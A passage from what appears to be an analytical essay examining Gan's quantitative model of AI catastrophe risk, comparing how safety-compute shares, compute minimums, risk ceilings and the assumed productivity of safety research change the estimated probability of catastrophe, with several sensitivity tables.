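| 3.3% | 3.3 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 1.17 |

A company that neglects safety today seems much better placed than one that takes it seriously. At 1 percent, Gan's plan keeps both promises even if safety research is just over a third as productive as the fit implies. At 20 percent there is almost no margin, and the plan fails at the fitted productivity.

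The reason is that the fit sets a month of today's safety research to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard, whether that research uses 1 percent of compute or 20 percent. If 1 percent is enough to do that, each chip-hour must be very productive, and the company can still increase its safety compute a hundredfold. A company already at 20 percent can increase it only fivefold. Gan found a similar effect in the allocation paper with an 18 percent starting share, where extra safety compute achieves so little that slowing capability research becomes the better option.

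### Whether that is sensible

It would be reasonable to hold constant what today's effort achieves if someone had observed it. If we knew from experience that a year of safety work had cut the danger by almost two thirds, and then learned that companies had spent less on it than we thought, we should conclude that safety research is more productive than we had believed.

But the 40 percent cut is a judgment about a future policy, and nobody has observed one like it. The forecasters presumably had some idea of how much safety work companies do. If they learned that the share was 1 percent instead of 5, they might well expect less from a year of that work.

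The opposite approach is to fix what a given share of compute achieves. A company that puts 1 percent of its compute into safety then learns more slowly today than one that puts in 5 percent, but both would learn equally fast if they put in all of it. The lowest productivity at which both promises could be kept is 0.57 for every starting share. The danger at full speed does depend on the starting share, because a company that does less safety research enters the last months with less protection.

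The next table compares the two approaches, using the constant safety share that customers can fund with the 11.5 percent budget. Each cell gives two probabilities of catastrophe, first at full speed and then with the extra safety compute. Apart from the 5 percent row, the figures are newly calculated from Gan's equations.

| Safety share today | Safety share after the increase | If today's effort has a fixed effect | If a given share has a fixed effect |
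|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.6% | 75% → 26% | 87% → 62% |
| 3.3% | 13.4% | 75% → 51% | 79% → 60% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 75% → 58% | 75% → 58% |
| 20% | 26.5% | 75% → 71% | 51% → 44% |

The company that starts with the least safety research ends up safest in the third column and in the most danger in the fourth. We can't use the data on safety shares to determine which approach is right, because the disagreement is about what the work achieves.

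The second approach seems closer to the truth for large changes. Under the first, a company that gives safety 1 percent of its compute could learn 5.5 times as fast by moving all of it to safety, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, and having a hundred times as many chips would not produce more of them. The square root is also an assumption, and no company has tried an expansion close to that size. The first approach is still partly right, because a field that has had little compute probably has experiments left to run that need little of it, so the first large increase could achieve more than later ones.

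For the share that Anthropic reported, the choice matters less. Replacing 5 percent with 3.3 percent changes the final probability from 58 percent to 51 percent under one approach and to 60 percent under the other. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about the calculation's starting figure of 75 percent.

### The productivity of safety research

A mistake about productivity matters more than an equally large mistake about the share, because in the formula for the two promises, productivity multiplies all of safety learning, while the share affects only half of it, and only through a square root. Halving productivity makes the promises as hard to keep as raising the starting share from 5 to 33 percent.

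Productivity also changes the effect of a fixed compute rule. Gan tested minimums that give safety 25 percent of compute and leave 7.7 percent for capability research. This delays the end of the takeoff by a year. The table gives the probability of catastrophe at four levels of productivity. Gan rescaled the hazards so that the probability at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity, relative to the fitted value | Probability of catastrophe with the compute minimums |
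|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% |

Even an auditor who verified the 25 percent perfectly couldn't tell which row applied. If safety research did nothing to make models safer, the minimums would raise the probability by 5 percentage points, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models.

The effect of a risk ceiling depends even more on productivity. At the fitted value, Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 64.5 percent. At half that productivity, with the hazards again rescaled to give 75 percent at full speed, the ceiling delays development by 25 months, far beyond the deadline, and raises the probability to 82 percent. The monthly hazard is lower than its full-speed peak, but it lasts so many more months that the total risk is higher. Without the rescaling, the models are as dangerous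 as before and only the research is weaker. The full-speed probability is then 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent, though with an even longer delay.

Gan notes that nobody has measured productivity in units of hazard, so the fitted value depends on the judgment that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. If the pause would lower it to 30 percent, the fitted yield rises from 0.086 to 0.117 a month, and the best customer-funded schedule leaves a 43 percent probability of catastrophe. If the pause would lower it only to 50 percent, the yield falls to 0.060 and the best schedule leaves a 58 percent probability. Changing this one judgment by ten points in either direction therefore changes the result by about as much as the extra safety compute was supposed to achieve in the less favourable case.

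The productivity figure also combines three more specific unknowns, one of which is how quickly returns diminish. If learning rises with the safety share to the power 0.2 instead of 0.5, moving all compute to safety speeds up learning by only 41 percent. The lowest productivity at which both promises can be kept then rises from 0.57 to 1.11 (new calculation), so no rule could keep both even if the fitted yield were right.

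How well safety knowledge carries over to stronger models also matters. If half of it is lost over the takeoff period, Gan's plan needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. Most of the early learning in the plan comes from the weakest model, so the plan does much worse when that knowledge goes out of date.

The third is whether safety research depends on its share of compute or on the amount. Gan's baseline uses the share, so a company that keeps 5 percent of its compute in safety learns no faster after its total compute has grown eightfold. If safety learning also rises with the amount of compute, the probability of catastrophe under the compute minimums is 4 percent instead of 16 percent. Even exact measurements of the share and growth of safety compute would not show which version is correct.
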